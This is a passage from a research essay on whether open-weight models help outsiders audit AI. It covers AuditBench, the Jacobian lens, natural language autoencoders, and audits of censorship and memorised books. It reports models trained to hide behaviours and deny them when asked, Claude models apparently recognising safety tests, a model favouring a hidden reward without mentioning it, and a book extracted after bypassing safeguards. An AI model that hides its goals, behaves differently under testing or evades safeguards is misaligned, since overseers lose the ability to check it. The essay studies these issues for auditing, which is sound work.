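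This is convincing for a system with a long record of decisions, such as software that a health insurer has used for years. It is less convincing for a new model or for a harm too serious to wait for. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a middle position. It argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because that shows how the system actually behaves, and it treats the question of when they need more as open.

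### Whether white-box tools find more

Some results since 2024 favour white-box tools. In one experiment in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a model refused to state a person's gender while its activations carried strong signals for "female". *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a test for bias that steers the model's activations instead of rewording the prompt. This test often found substantial bias where a black-box test found little. A different black-box test then confirmed the bias, so the evidence was also in the outputs, but the auditors knew to look for it because of the white-box result.

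The broadest comparison is less favourable. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either sample conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two training methods to stop the model from admitting the behaviour when asked, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make up to ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if at least one was right.

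The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with an ordinary chat interface and 58.0% with the best black-box tool, which had a second AI model write many different openings for the target model to continue as raw text, outside the chat format. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made the agent slightly worse on the models trained more robustly against admitting their faults. Steering towards honesty cut success to 22.3% overall, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

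SAEs did help in some cases. In one set-up, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs through chat alone, 8 of 16 with an SAE, and 15 of 16 with each of two black-box tools.

This is good evidence that white-box access does not automatically make an auditor better at finding hidden behaviour. But the agent often failed to use evidence it had. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE turned up features about competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A more capable agent might have followed the clue. Planted behaviours may also differ from those that arise by accident, and the main results cover only one base model. The most successful black-box tools need more control over the prompt than a chat window gives.

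The experiment depended on open weights. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours by retraining Llama, and their SAE tool used the SAE that Goodfire had published for the same model. Most of the researchers had ties to Anthropic, which could have run a similar test privately on Claude, but nobody outside the company could have rerun that test.

Other white-box methods may do better than those in AuditBench. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) fine-tunes a limited set of a model's weights on examples of a suspected behaviour. This can expose the behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it, which is where black-box tests are weakest. However, the auditor must already suspect the right kind of behaviour, and the researchers have not established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm.

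### What researchers do with the weights

Few people who say that open models help research have counted the papers that needed them. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) did so in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They chose eight families of open-weight models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, and reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers that named each family in the title or abstract. Of 557 papers, 258 used a model in a way that required the weights (242 without duplicates, since some papers came up under two families). For comparison, they found 137 papers that used the closed models GPT-3, GPT-4 or Claude 3.

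They sorted what the researchers did into eight kinds of use. A paper can count towards several.

| Use | What it involves | Share of the 258 papers | Needs the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Training the model further for a particular task | 67% | Mostly |
| Examination | Analysing the model's internals | 27% | Mostly |
| Compression | Making the model smaller or cheaper to run | 27% | Yes |
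| Modification | Other changes, such as letting it handle longer texts | 16% | Yes |
| Continued pretraining | Adding general knowledge from a large body of text | 8% | Yes |
| Combination | Merging models or parts of models | 8% | Yes |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measuring how the model runs on particular chips | 1% | Yes |
| Prompting | Sending inputs and reading outputs | Not counted | No |

All 129 papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3 used prompting, and none fine-tuned the models. Miller and colleagues had to search specifically for papers that fine-tuned a closed model, and found eight, all using OpenAI's interface. That interface accepted at most 512 megabytes of training data, down from a gigabyte earlier in their project. It returned only a few summary statistics, so a researcher could see that a model had improved at a task but not what had changed inside it.

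About 87% of the open-model papers had an author at a university or other educational institution, 50% had one at a company, and about 35% had both. Researchers at American organisations contributed to roughly 65% of the papers, those at Chinese organisations to 38%, and those at British and Canadian organisations to 6% each. Not all of these researchers were independent of the developers, since one paper in the sample is by Meta researchers who extended Meta's Llama 2.

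The CSET study establishes that many researchers use the weights, but it supports other conclusions less well. Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted an open model, so the table doesn't show what share of research on open models needs the weights. The finding that researchers only prompt closed models largely reflects what the interfaces allow. A sample of published papers also can't show what the researchers would have done without the weights. Some might have dropped the project, while others might have answered a similar question through an interface.

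Published papers also leave out most of what companies do privately, and universities publish more than companies whatever models they use. Citations measure attention from other researchers, which is a poor guide to practical value. The newest models in the sample date from April 2024, which is old for this field.

The 27% of papers that examined models, about 70 in all, are the ones relevant to the case for inspecting internals. Most of the rest adapted models or made them cheaper to run, which shows the value of having the weights more than the value of understanding them. Such work can still benefit others. One team used GPT-2 to develop a way for models to process long texts with less memory, and at least seven other papers in the sample adopted the method.

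### Three studies of Olmo

Ai2 makes the Olmo models, so it has a direct interest in this question. Its *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists several outside studies of Olmo as proof of what open research makes possible, and calls a fully open model "essential" to all of them. Three of these studies show what outsiders have learned and how much of it depended on full openness.

The study of bias in medicine appears to be *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025). Earlier researchers had asked GPT-4 to write short descriptions of imaginary patients. It made 97% of patients with rheumatoid arthritis female, compared with about 66% in reality. Ahsan and colleagues wanted to know what caused this bias inside a model, and used an early Olmo model because GPT-4's internals were closed. Olmo had the same bias, making 98% of patients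 with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, female, compared with about 64% in the United States.

They looked for the source using activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They gave Olmo the sentence "The patient is Male" and saved the layer 18 MLP's output at the word "Male". They then pasted it over the same MLP's output at the end of the disease name while Olmo wrote a new description. The patch did not reverse the bias at its original strength, but doubling its strength made every patient male, and little else in the description changed in their example. Race was harder to change and seemed to be spread over more of the model.

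As with steering, a successful patch doesn't show how the model normally produces its output. But patching lets a researcher assign a gender to a patient without changing the medical notes, then check whether the model's advice changes. These experiments would work on any open-weight model, so full openness was convenient but not necessary.

Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, studied how models handle the names of drugs. Many names end in a part that indicates the type of drug, such as "-cillin" for penicillin-like antibiotics. The researchers invented drugs such as "dimicillin" and found that models often described them as real medicines. They also measured how far a model's knowledge of a real drug depends on the ending of its name:

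ending's share = (p_ending − p_neither) / (p_full − p_neither)

Each p is the probability the model gives to the correct description. Suppose p is 0.9 for the full name "ampicillin", 0.7 for "dimicillin", which keeps only the ending, and 0.1 for "dimiglimto", which keeps neither part. The ending's share is then (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75, so most of the model's apparent knowledge of ampicillin would come from the ending "-cillin". In the study's multiple-choice test, Olmo 3 relied mainly on the ending for 120 of 653 drugs and on the whole name for 115. For most of the rest, it did not reliably distinguish the real name from an invented one.

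The shortcut can cause errors. For example, Olmo 3 confused the drug antazoline with naphazoline and described the wrong mechanism. Asking the models to explain their answers rarely revealed the shortcut. Three models each explained their answers for 70 real drugs where they had relied on the name's ending. They chose the matching description 172 times, but only 7 of those explanations mentioned the ending. This supports Casper and colleagues' complaint about models' explanations.

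The parts of the study required different levels of access. The invented names worked on closed models from Google and OpenAI. Measuring the ending's share required probabilities. Activation patching required the weights. It traced the effect to the early and middle layers and gave similar results on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Only two parts needed a fully open model. The researchers counted how often each drug appears in Olmo's training data and found that Olmo tends to rely more on the whole name for common drugs, although the correlations are weak (0.17 and 0.19, where 1 is perfect). They also used Olmo's checkpoints to show that it learns the endings early in training and individual drugs later.

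*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest case for full openness. Developers try to remove benchmark questions from training data because a model that has seen the questions will score too well. Their filters mostly look for matching text, but Spiesberger and colleagues looked for questions with the same content in different words. They searched all the data from the later stages of Olmo 3's training and 1% from the earlier stages, using one AI model to find similar passages and another to judge whether they were true duplicates.

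They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple programming exercises, and for 76% of the harder CodeForces problems. The best standard filter would have removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and hardly any of the MBPP ones. They also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a benchmark Ai2 had used to report Olmo's performance. Ai2 has since corrected the error.

To measure the effect, they fine-tuned models on reworded questions from half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, at a rate based on what they had found in Olmo's data. Scores on the other half were about 10 to 11 percentage points higher than after the same training without duplicates. Part of Olmo's gap arose because the comparison model got worse, but two Qwen models, whose training data is secret, showed similar effects. The effect varies between benchmarks, and reworded questions barely helped on ZebraLogic.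 Ettinger and colleagues had seen similar variation when they trained Olmo 3 with and without leaked questions. Some scores fell substantially without them, but a complete leak of the mathematics benchmark GSM8K had brought no improvement.

Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a finding that was useful to others. It led a developer to fix an error, and it bears on benchmark scores that companies and governments use to judge progress. The medical studies have had less demonstrated benefit so far. Mo and colleagues offer their method as a tool for auditing medical models and a target for later safety work, but its practical value depends on someone using it.

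### Whether weights are enough

Some advocates of openness think publishing a model's weights isn't enough. James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, calls publishing only the weights "open distribution" in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). Landay argues that without the training data, researchers can't study how that data shapes a model's cultural assumptions or audit how fairly the model represents different groups. The Open Source Initiative makes a similar argument and extends it to users who want to know why a model gave an answer, or whether to trust it.

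Landay is right about the origins of a model's assumptions. For example, a biased model may have copied the bias from its training text or made it worse, and the weights alone can't show which. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) compares a medical model with the hospital notes it learned from. In 65.6% of the statistically significant results, the model's associations between patients' race or gender and the language used about them contradicted the notes. The paper concludes that the model mostly amplified bias instead of inheriting it. That conclusion may be premature, because some of the bias could have come from the general text that ClinicalBERT's base model had already learned from. Even so, the comparison required the notes.

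But the claim about fairness goes too far. Researchers found GPT-4's skewed patients from its outputs alone, and Ahsan and colleagues found and changed the corresponding activations in Olmo without using its training data. None of the models in the CSET sample had open pretraining data either, and researchers still got 258 papers out of them. Which kind of access people need depends on the question:

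| Question | What it takes | Who has studied it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model accept an invented drug as real? | Outputs | Mo and colleagues |
| Which activations control a patient's gender? | Weights | Ahsan and colleagues |
| How much would leaked questions raise a model's score? | Weights | Spiesberger and colleagues, on Qwen |
| Did benchmark questions leak into training? | Training data | Spiesberger and colleagues, on Olmo 3 |
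| Does the model know common drugs better as individual drugs? | Weights and training data | Mo and colleagues |
| When in training does a shortcut appear? | Checkpoints | Mo and colleagues |

The Open Source Initiative's question about why a model gave an answer can mean two things. Researchers need the weights to find which activations produced the answer, but they need the training data to find which documents the model learned it from. Someone deciding whether to trust a benchmark score also needs the training data, because the score means little if the model was trained on the benchmark's questions.

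However, publishing the data can embarrass the developer. Spiesberger and colleagues could find the leaked questions only because Ai2 made its data public. They warn readers not to conclude that Olmo is unusually contaminated, since that would punish Ai2 for its openness. Developers that publish only weights avoid this kind of embarrassment, and those that publish neither weights nor data avoid even more.

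## The case from independent checking: testing what developers say about their models

Ai2 corrected its ZebraLogic results because outsiders checked its training data. Open weights make similar corrections possible for claims about a model's behaviour and internals. Developers often test their own models carefully, but they also want those models to look capable and safe. People with no stake in the result can check whether the tests are sound.

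Outsiders can check a developer's work in three ways:

| Check | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a method on another model | The method works beyond the developer's own model | The method may be weak, or the models may differ |
| Repeat a finding on the same model | The result doesn't depend on who runs the test | The developer or the outsider made a mistake |
| Look for something the developer did not report | The developer's account was incomplete | The search may have missed it |

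Researchers can test a developer's statement directly only by repeating the finding on the same model, which requires white-box access if the statement is about internals. Repeating a method on another model is easier to arrange, because the developer can publish the method and keep its own model private, as Anthropic did twice in 2026.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the model is inclined to say, either next or later. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, present it as a refinement of the logit lens. The logit lens multiplies a middle-layer activation by the model's unembedding matrix, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works poorly in early layers, because the model encodes information differently there. The J-lens corrects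 for this by estimating what the remaining layers would do.

The first step is to run a prompt through the model and calculate how a tiny change in each number of the activation at layer ℓ would change each number in the last layer. The result is a square table called a Jacobian. For a model with a hidden size of 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. The second step is to average many such tables:

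J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t)

Here t is the position of the changed activation, and t′ is the same position or any later one. The average covers these pairs of positions across 1,000 prompts. A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix the model's general inclination to say a word with the use that this prompt makes of it, and averaging is meant to isolate the general inclination. The last step applies the average to the activation that the researcher wants to read:

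lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Multiplying h_ℓ by J_ℓ estimates the effect of h_ℓ on the last layer. The function norm rescales the result, the final table, W_U, gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The researcher then reads off the highest-scoring tokens.

Suppose activations have only two numbers, and in the last layer the first stands for "spider" and the second for "the". An earlier layer stores them in the opposite order, so its activation (1, 3) is mostly "spider". The logit lens would wrongly decode this as mostly "the". J_ℓ would be the table that swaps the two numbers, giving (3, 1). Without the rescaling, softmax turns this into 88% "spider" and 12% "the".

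*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the J-lens, "spiders" was the top word in layers 22 to 24, although the word is not in the prompt and need not be in the answer. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Claude uses such words by swapping one for another in its activations. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. *J-Space* also reports a broader test, in which swaps at ordinary strength produced the intended answer in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength raised this to 101.

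Gurnee and colleagues conclude that Claude has a small "workspace" of concepts that it can report and reason with, while most routine processing happens outside it. They also found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in Claude's activations during safety tests, and take them as signs that Claude recognised the tests. The second finding is one of the claims about Claude that outsiders would most want to check, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

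### Replications on open models

Anthropic sent a draft to Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and published his response in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Nanda and two researchers he supervises, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They used 25 prompts of 128 tokens each and wrote new test questions to suit the model.

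| What they tested | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Finding an English concept behind a prompt in another language | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Finding the correct spelling behind a typing error | Replicated |
| Finding a concept that a passage suggests but doesn't name | Low scores, but Nanda counts it as a success because the test accepted only one answer |
| Changing what the model reports by swapping concepts | Weak effect in the expected direction |
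| Getting the model to hold a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Finding the middle step of a two-step fact | Inconclusive |
| Finding a planned rhyme | Failed |
| Finding the middle steps of a sum | Failed |

The test on two-step facts seemed to succeed at first. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might first work out "France" and then "Paris". If it does, there should be layers where swapping "France" for another country changes the answer more reliably than swapping "Paris" does. Gurnee and colleagues found such layers in Claude, but in Qwen, swapping "Paris" always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that "France" and "Paris" were so closely related in Qwen's activations that changing one also changed the other.

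Nanda says that the core claims replicated, which is a little generous. In his review of the evidence from Claude, he was especially persuaded by the swaps of middle steps, the planned rhymes and the orderly steps in arithmetic. These results failed or were inconclusive on Qwen. He suggests that his team may have made mistakes or that Qwen may be too weak, and either could be true. The replication does support the simpler claim that the J-lens can find relevant words that the model has not written.

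It also produced a new finding about Qwen. On ambiguous sentences, like puns and lines of verse without context, the lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean". When the team steered against these tokens, Qwen recognised the puns and wordplay less often. Nanda calls the result preliminary, since steering can also simply damage a model. Still, his team found it in a non-Anthropic model within weeks of getting the draft.

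The method spread quickly because it takes little computing power. Nanda's team made a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion weights in about an hour, using four prompts and eight high-end chips. The maker of *JLence* reimplemented the method from its description and ran it on a laptop with Qwen and Gemma models of up to 9 billion weights. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, reused lenses that someone else had published for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5.

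Some of this work improved on the original. Gurnee and colleagues had found the lens's output mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of a model. Blank and colleagues (2026), in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, showed that flaws in the lens caused at least part of this problem. The unreadable output therefore doesn't establish that early layers contain no concepts the model could put into words. They changed how the lens calculates slopes so that errors build up less from layer to layer. For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with their version and at layer 14 with the J-lens. Their version had no advantage on the smallest models they tried, but its advantage grew with model size, up to DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 284 billion weights.

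Other work used the lens for new purposes. In *jspace lenses*, solarkyle published lenses for five Gemma and Qwen models and trained a classifier on their output to predict when a model would get a trivia question wrong. Trained on one small Gemma model, the classifier scored 0.74 to 0.78 on the other Gemmas, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This result is moderate, but the classifier did not have to be retrained for each model.

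*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, compared the J-lens with the logit lens on 60 prompts. The J-lens did worse in all 11 layers tested of GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Building the lens from more text did not help. The code passed a sensible check, since replacing J_ℓ with a table that changes nothing gave exactly the logit lens. But the experiment mainly measured how well each lens predicted the next few tokens, and the J-lens is supposed to find concepts that a model may never output. GPT-2 is also a small model from 2019 on which the logit lens works unusually well. The result is a good reason not to assume that the J-lens suits every model, but it is weak evidence about Claude.

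### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published the method in May 2026. They build an NLA from two modified copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to turn it back into the activation. Training makes this error as small as possible:

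L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

AR(z) is the reconstructed activation. For each activation, the verbaliser generates descriptions, and training reinforces the ones that lead to a more accurate reconstruction. The usual score is 1 − L/L₀, where L₀ is the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction was no better than that guess, and 1 means it was perfect. The NLAs for Claude reached 0.6 to 0.8.

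The formula doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. Without precautions, early versions sometimes produced garbled text that still gave good reconstructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both copies on short texts in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. An NLA gets its style, and perhaps some of its assumptions, from these guesses.

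Anthropic has used NLAs to investigate Claude before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples with the question translated into English but the answer left in the original language. This is a good test of the method because the discovery confirmed what the NLA's descriptions had suggested.

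The best-known results concern whether Claude can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, where Claude never mentioned any suspicion. In real conversations the figure was below 1%. However, the researchers read 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if a single description mentioned a test. They say the percentages are useful for comparing tests but should not be read as how often Claude believes it is being tested.

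They also ran a contest with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that they had trained to have a hidden motive. Without access to the training data, an AI auditor with an NLA identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% with other interpretability tools. That is a large relative improvement, but the auditor still failed in more than four out of five attempts.

Anthropic acknowledges that NLAs often invent details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the original text. Claims about a text's general theme are more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recur over several tokens are more likely to be true. Further training did not make false claims rarer. Readers can check a quotation against the text, but they can't check a claim about the model's thoughts that way, so Anthropic's researchers look for other evidence before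 they fully trust a description.

Anthropic published its training code and ready-made natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for four open-weight models. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion of *Natural Language Autoencoders* listed them as Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. This saved outsiders a lot of money, since the main stage of training for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Neuronpedia lets people try two of the four NLAs in a browser. Anyone can request up to 120 explanations an hour, according to a post also titled *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026).

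Outside tests of the method have had mixed results. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) tested it on four models from three families. The researchers took models trained to conceal a secret word, subtracted the original model's activations from those of the trained model, and had a natural language autoencoder describe the difference. This revealed the word for most of the models.

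*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports less favourable findings from two researchers. Chalnev independently built a similar system whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. So a description can identify an activation without explaining it. Anurin studied the NLAs that Anthropic had released and found that they mostly summarise the input and rely heavily on made-up quotations. This is much more direct evidence about the quality of Anthropic's NLAs than a test of a rebuilt version would be.

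Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that Qwen3-8B was better at guessing a writer's native language from an NLA's descriptions than from the writer's essay. This suggests that the descriptions contained information Qwen could not report. But training that kept improving the reconstruction score made the descriptions less useful for some tasks. Mossing works at Anthropic and Bazzani took part in its fellowship programme, so this was not an independent check. However, anyone with enough computing power can repeat it because Qwen3-8B is an open-weight model.

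### What outsiders cannot check about Claude

All this work makes it more likely that the J-lens and NLAs do something useful on Claude too. It can't confirm that Claude showed signs of recognising a test on 26% of SWE-bench problems, or that swapping "spider" for "ant" changed its answer. As Nanda's results show, a method can work on both Qwen and Claude and still give very different numbers for the two models.

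Anthropic did more than most companies to get outside criticism. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who wrote commentaries on the J-lens paper, suggested further experiments, and Anthropic added new analyses partly in response to their questions. But Anthropic's staff ran those analyses, and the commentators could not run experiments on Claude themselves.

Even claims about Claude's behaviour can be hard to check from outside. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then used an NLA to study why. They report that the behaviour seems impossible to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface, because it depends on settings that outsiders don't control. Outsiders therefore can't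 check the behaviour or the NLA's explanation of it.

### Censorship in Chinese models

Outsiders can download an open-weight model and test the same weights that the developer's statements are about. They can study political censorship, for example. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, refuses many questions about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or answers with the Chinese government's position. Anyone can see this by asking, but it is harder to find out which topics the model avoids, or what happens inside it when it avoids them.

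In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched for topics that models refuse to discuss. They wrote the opening words of a model's reply so that it continued as if it had already begun listing topics it must avoid. A program collected these topics, checked whether the model refused to discuss them, and used them to search for more. The researchers first tested the method on an Ai2 model for which they had a list of 36 forbidden topics, and found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts. They then found a pattern of political censorship in a version of R1 with 70 billion weights.

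Rager and colleagues also tested a claim by Perplexity, an AI search company, that it had removed the censorship from R1 in a modified version called R1-1776. The claim largely held for the version with 70 billion weights at full precision. But some of the refusals came back when they ran a compressed copy, which stores each weight with fewer digits. This matters because many people run compressed copies to save memory. The audit used only the model's outputs, but it required control over the start of the reply and the ability to run different versions of the same model.

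*Silent Alarm* (2026) proposes a similar comparison using internals. It applies the J-lens to a prompt to see whether words related to danger score highly, and compares the results across models and levels of compression. This is quicker than testing behaviour because nobody has to wait for the model to write an answer and grade it. However, a high score for "danger" would not show that the model goes on to act safely.

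In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) studied censorship in smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. These models normally write out their reasoning before they answer, but on sensitive questions they often skip it and give a refusal or a stock reply. Cyberey and Evans found a direction in the activations linked to this skipping. When they steered the models away from that direction, the models reasoned about the question again and the censorship could be removed.

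Their experiment shows that this behaviour can be controlled through the models' activations, which outputs alone could not have shown. It doesn't show whether DeepSeek deliberately trained the models to skip their reasoning. DeepSeek built these smaller models from Qwen and Llama models, which may be the source of some of the behaviour. For most users, the list of avoided topics is probably more useful than this evidence about how the censorship works.

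### Books that Llama memorised

Authors and publishers have sued several AI companies for training models on their books. One disputed point is how much of a book a model can reproduce. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) measured this for more than a dozen open-weight models.

They divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

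p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the first correct token, p₂ is the probability of the second given the first, and so on. For p to exceed one half, the model has to give the correct tokens an average probability of about 98.6%. This almost never happens by chance with ordinary prose, so a high p is strong evidence that the model memorised the passage. The calculation also finds passages that sampling would miss. If p is one in 1,000, a tester would need about 1,000 attempts to see the passage once, whereas the calculation takes a single run.

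Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce passages covering 42% of the first Harry Potter book with a probability above one half. For the largest model in Meta's first Llama generation, the figure was about 4%. In a later experiment, Llama 3.1 70B produced nearly the whole book when given just a few tokens from the start of the first chapter.

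The results did not fully support either side in the lawsuits. The same Llama model had memorised only about 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers suing Meta. In June 2025 the judge in that case found that Llama could not reproduce any significant part of the plaintiffs' books. That finding is compatible with the Harry Potter result, but someone who read only the ruling could easily conclude that Llama had memorised very little of anything.

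Cooper and colleagues used only output probabilities and did not examine activations. A company could offer the same test through an interface, but few commercial interfaces return probabilities for text that the user supplies, so the researchers needed the weights. The example therefore supports open weights more than it supports interpretability.

### Whether scrutiny discourages release

The audits of DeepSeek's and Meta's models and the discovery of leaked questions in Ai2's data could make openness embarrassing for developers. If developers respond by releasing less, later audits could become harder.

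There is some evidence against this. Ai2 released the Olmicro models, which are also fully open, after the leaked questions came to light. DeepSeek and Alibaba kept releasing weights after the censorship studies of 2025, including the DeepSeek and Qwen models that researchers later used to test the J-lens. Meta has become more cautious, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave safety as the reason when he wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. This evidence is inconclusive, because companies rarely explain why they didn't publish something, and a company that feared embarrassment would have little reason to admit it.

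Keeping weights private also protects a company less than the objection assumes. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues extracted nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet through its ordinary interface, after bypassing its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced about 77% and 70% of the book without a bypass, while GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%. These results were enough to embarrass a developer, even though the tests were less systematic than the ones on Llama, because the researchers had to get the models to generate the text and could not calculate its probability.

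The objection is stronger when an audit could lead to legal liability. A company can filter long quotations from the output of a model it hosts, but not from the output of downloaded copies. If a court decided that the weights contain a copy of a book, each download might count as distributing that copy. Evidence like that of Cooper and colleagues would make such copying easier to prove, and a developer could reasonably decide that the legal risk outweighs the benefits of release.

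## Whether findings on open models hold for the most capable ones

Outsiders have done most of this research on Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Olmo models. But many of the worries behind interpretability concern frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, and in December 2026 the leading ones are closed. The case for open inspection often depends on an unstated second step:

1. Outsiders can find out how open-weight models work.
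2. Much of what they find is also true of frontier models.
3. Open inspection therefore helps people understand frontier models.

The second step could fail in three ways. Frontier models may do things that open models can't. Methods that work on small models may be impractical on very large ones. Or the methods may be too unreliable to support conclusions about any model.

People who only want to understand an open model that is already in use don't need their findings to hold for the most capable models. A fault in Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matters to its users whether or not Claude shares it.

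### How far behind open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days each open model trailed the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an index of benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

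Other estimates differ. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has measured general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies a similar Epoch index to cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* separates benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones.

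| Source | What it measures | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General benchmarks, December 2026 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General benchmarks, average from January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

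Timing explains some of the spread, because a gap measured this way grows every day until the next open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind a month later. Barry's estimate predates those weights, from a time when the best open model for cybersecurity was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put its score at 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), but caution that some scores rest on only a few tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then found that the newer Kimi performed comparably to a closed model from June on three simulated networks. AISI concludes from this gap of about five months that the lag has broadly held.

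How far open models appear to trail closed ones also depends on the test. Developers may train on public benchmark questions without meaning to, as Ai2 did with Olmo, which may partly explain why open models look better on public benchmarks. They may do even worse on practical work. When Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks, on which the best closed models did well. Yet *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi scored 55 on another index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. No estimate includes unreleased models, so open models are probably further behind the best private ones.

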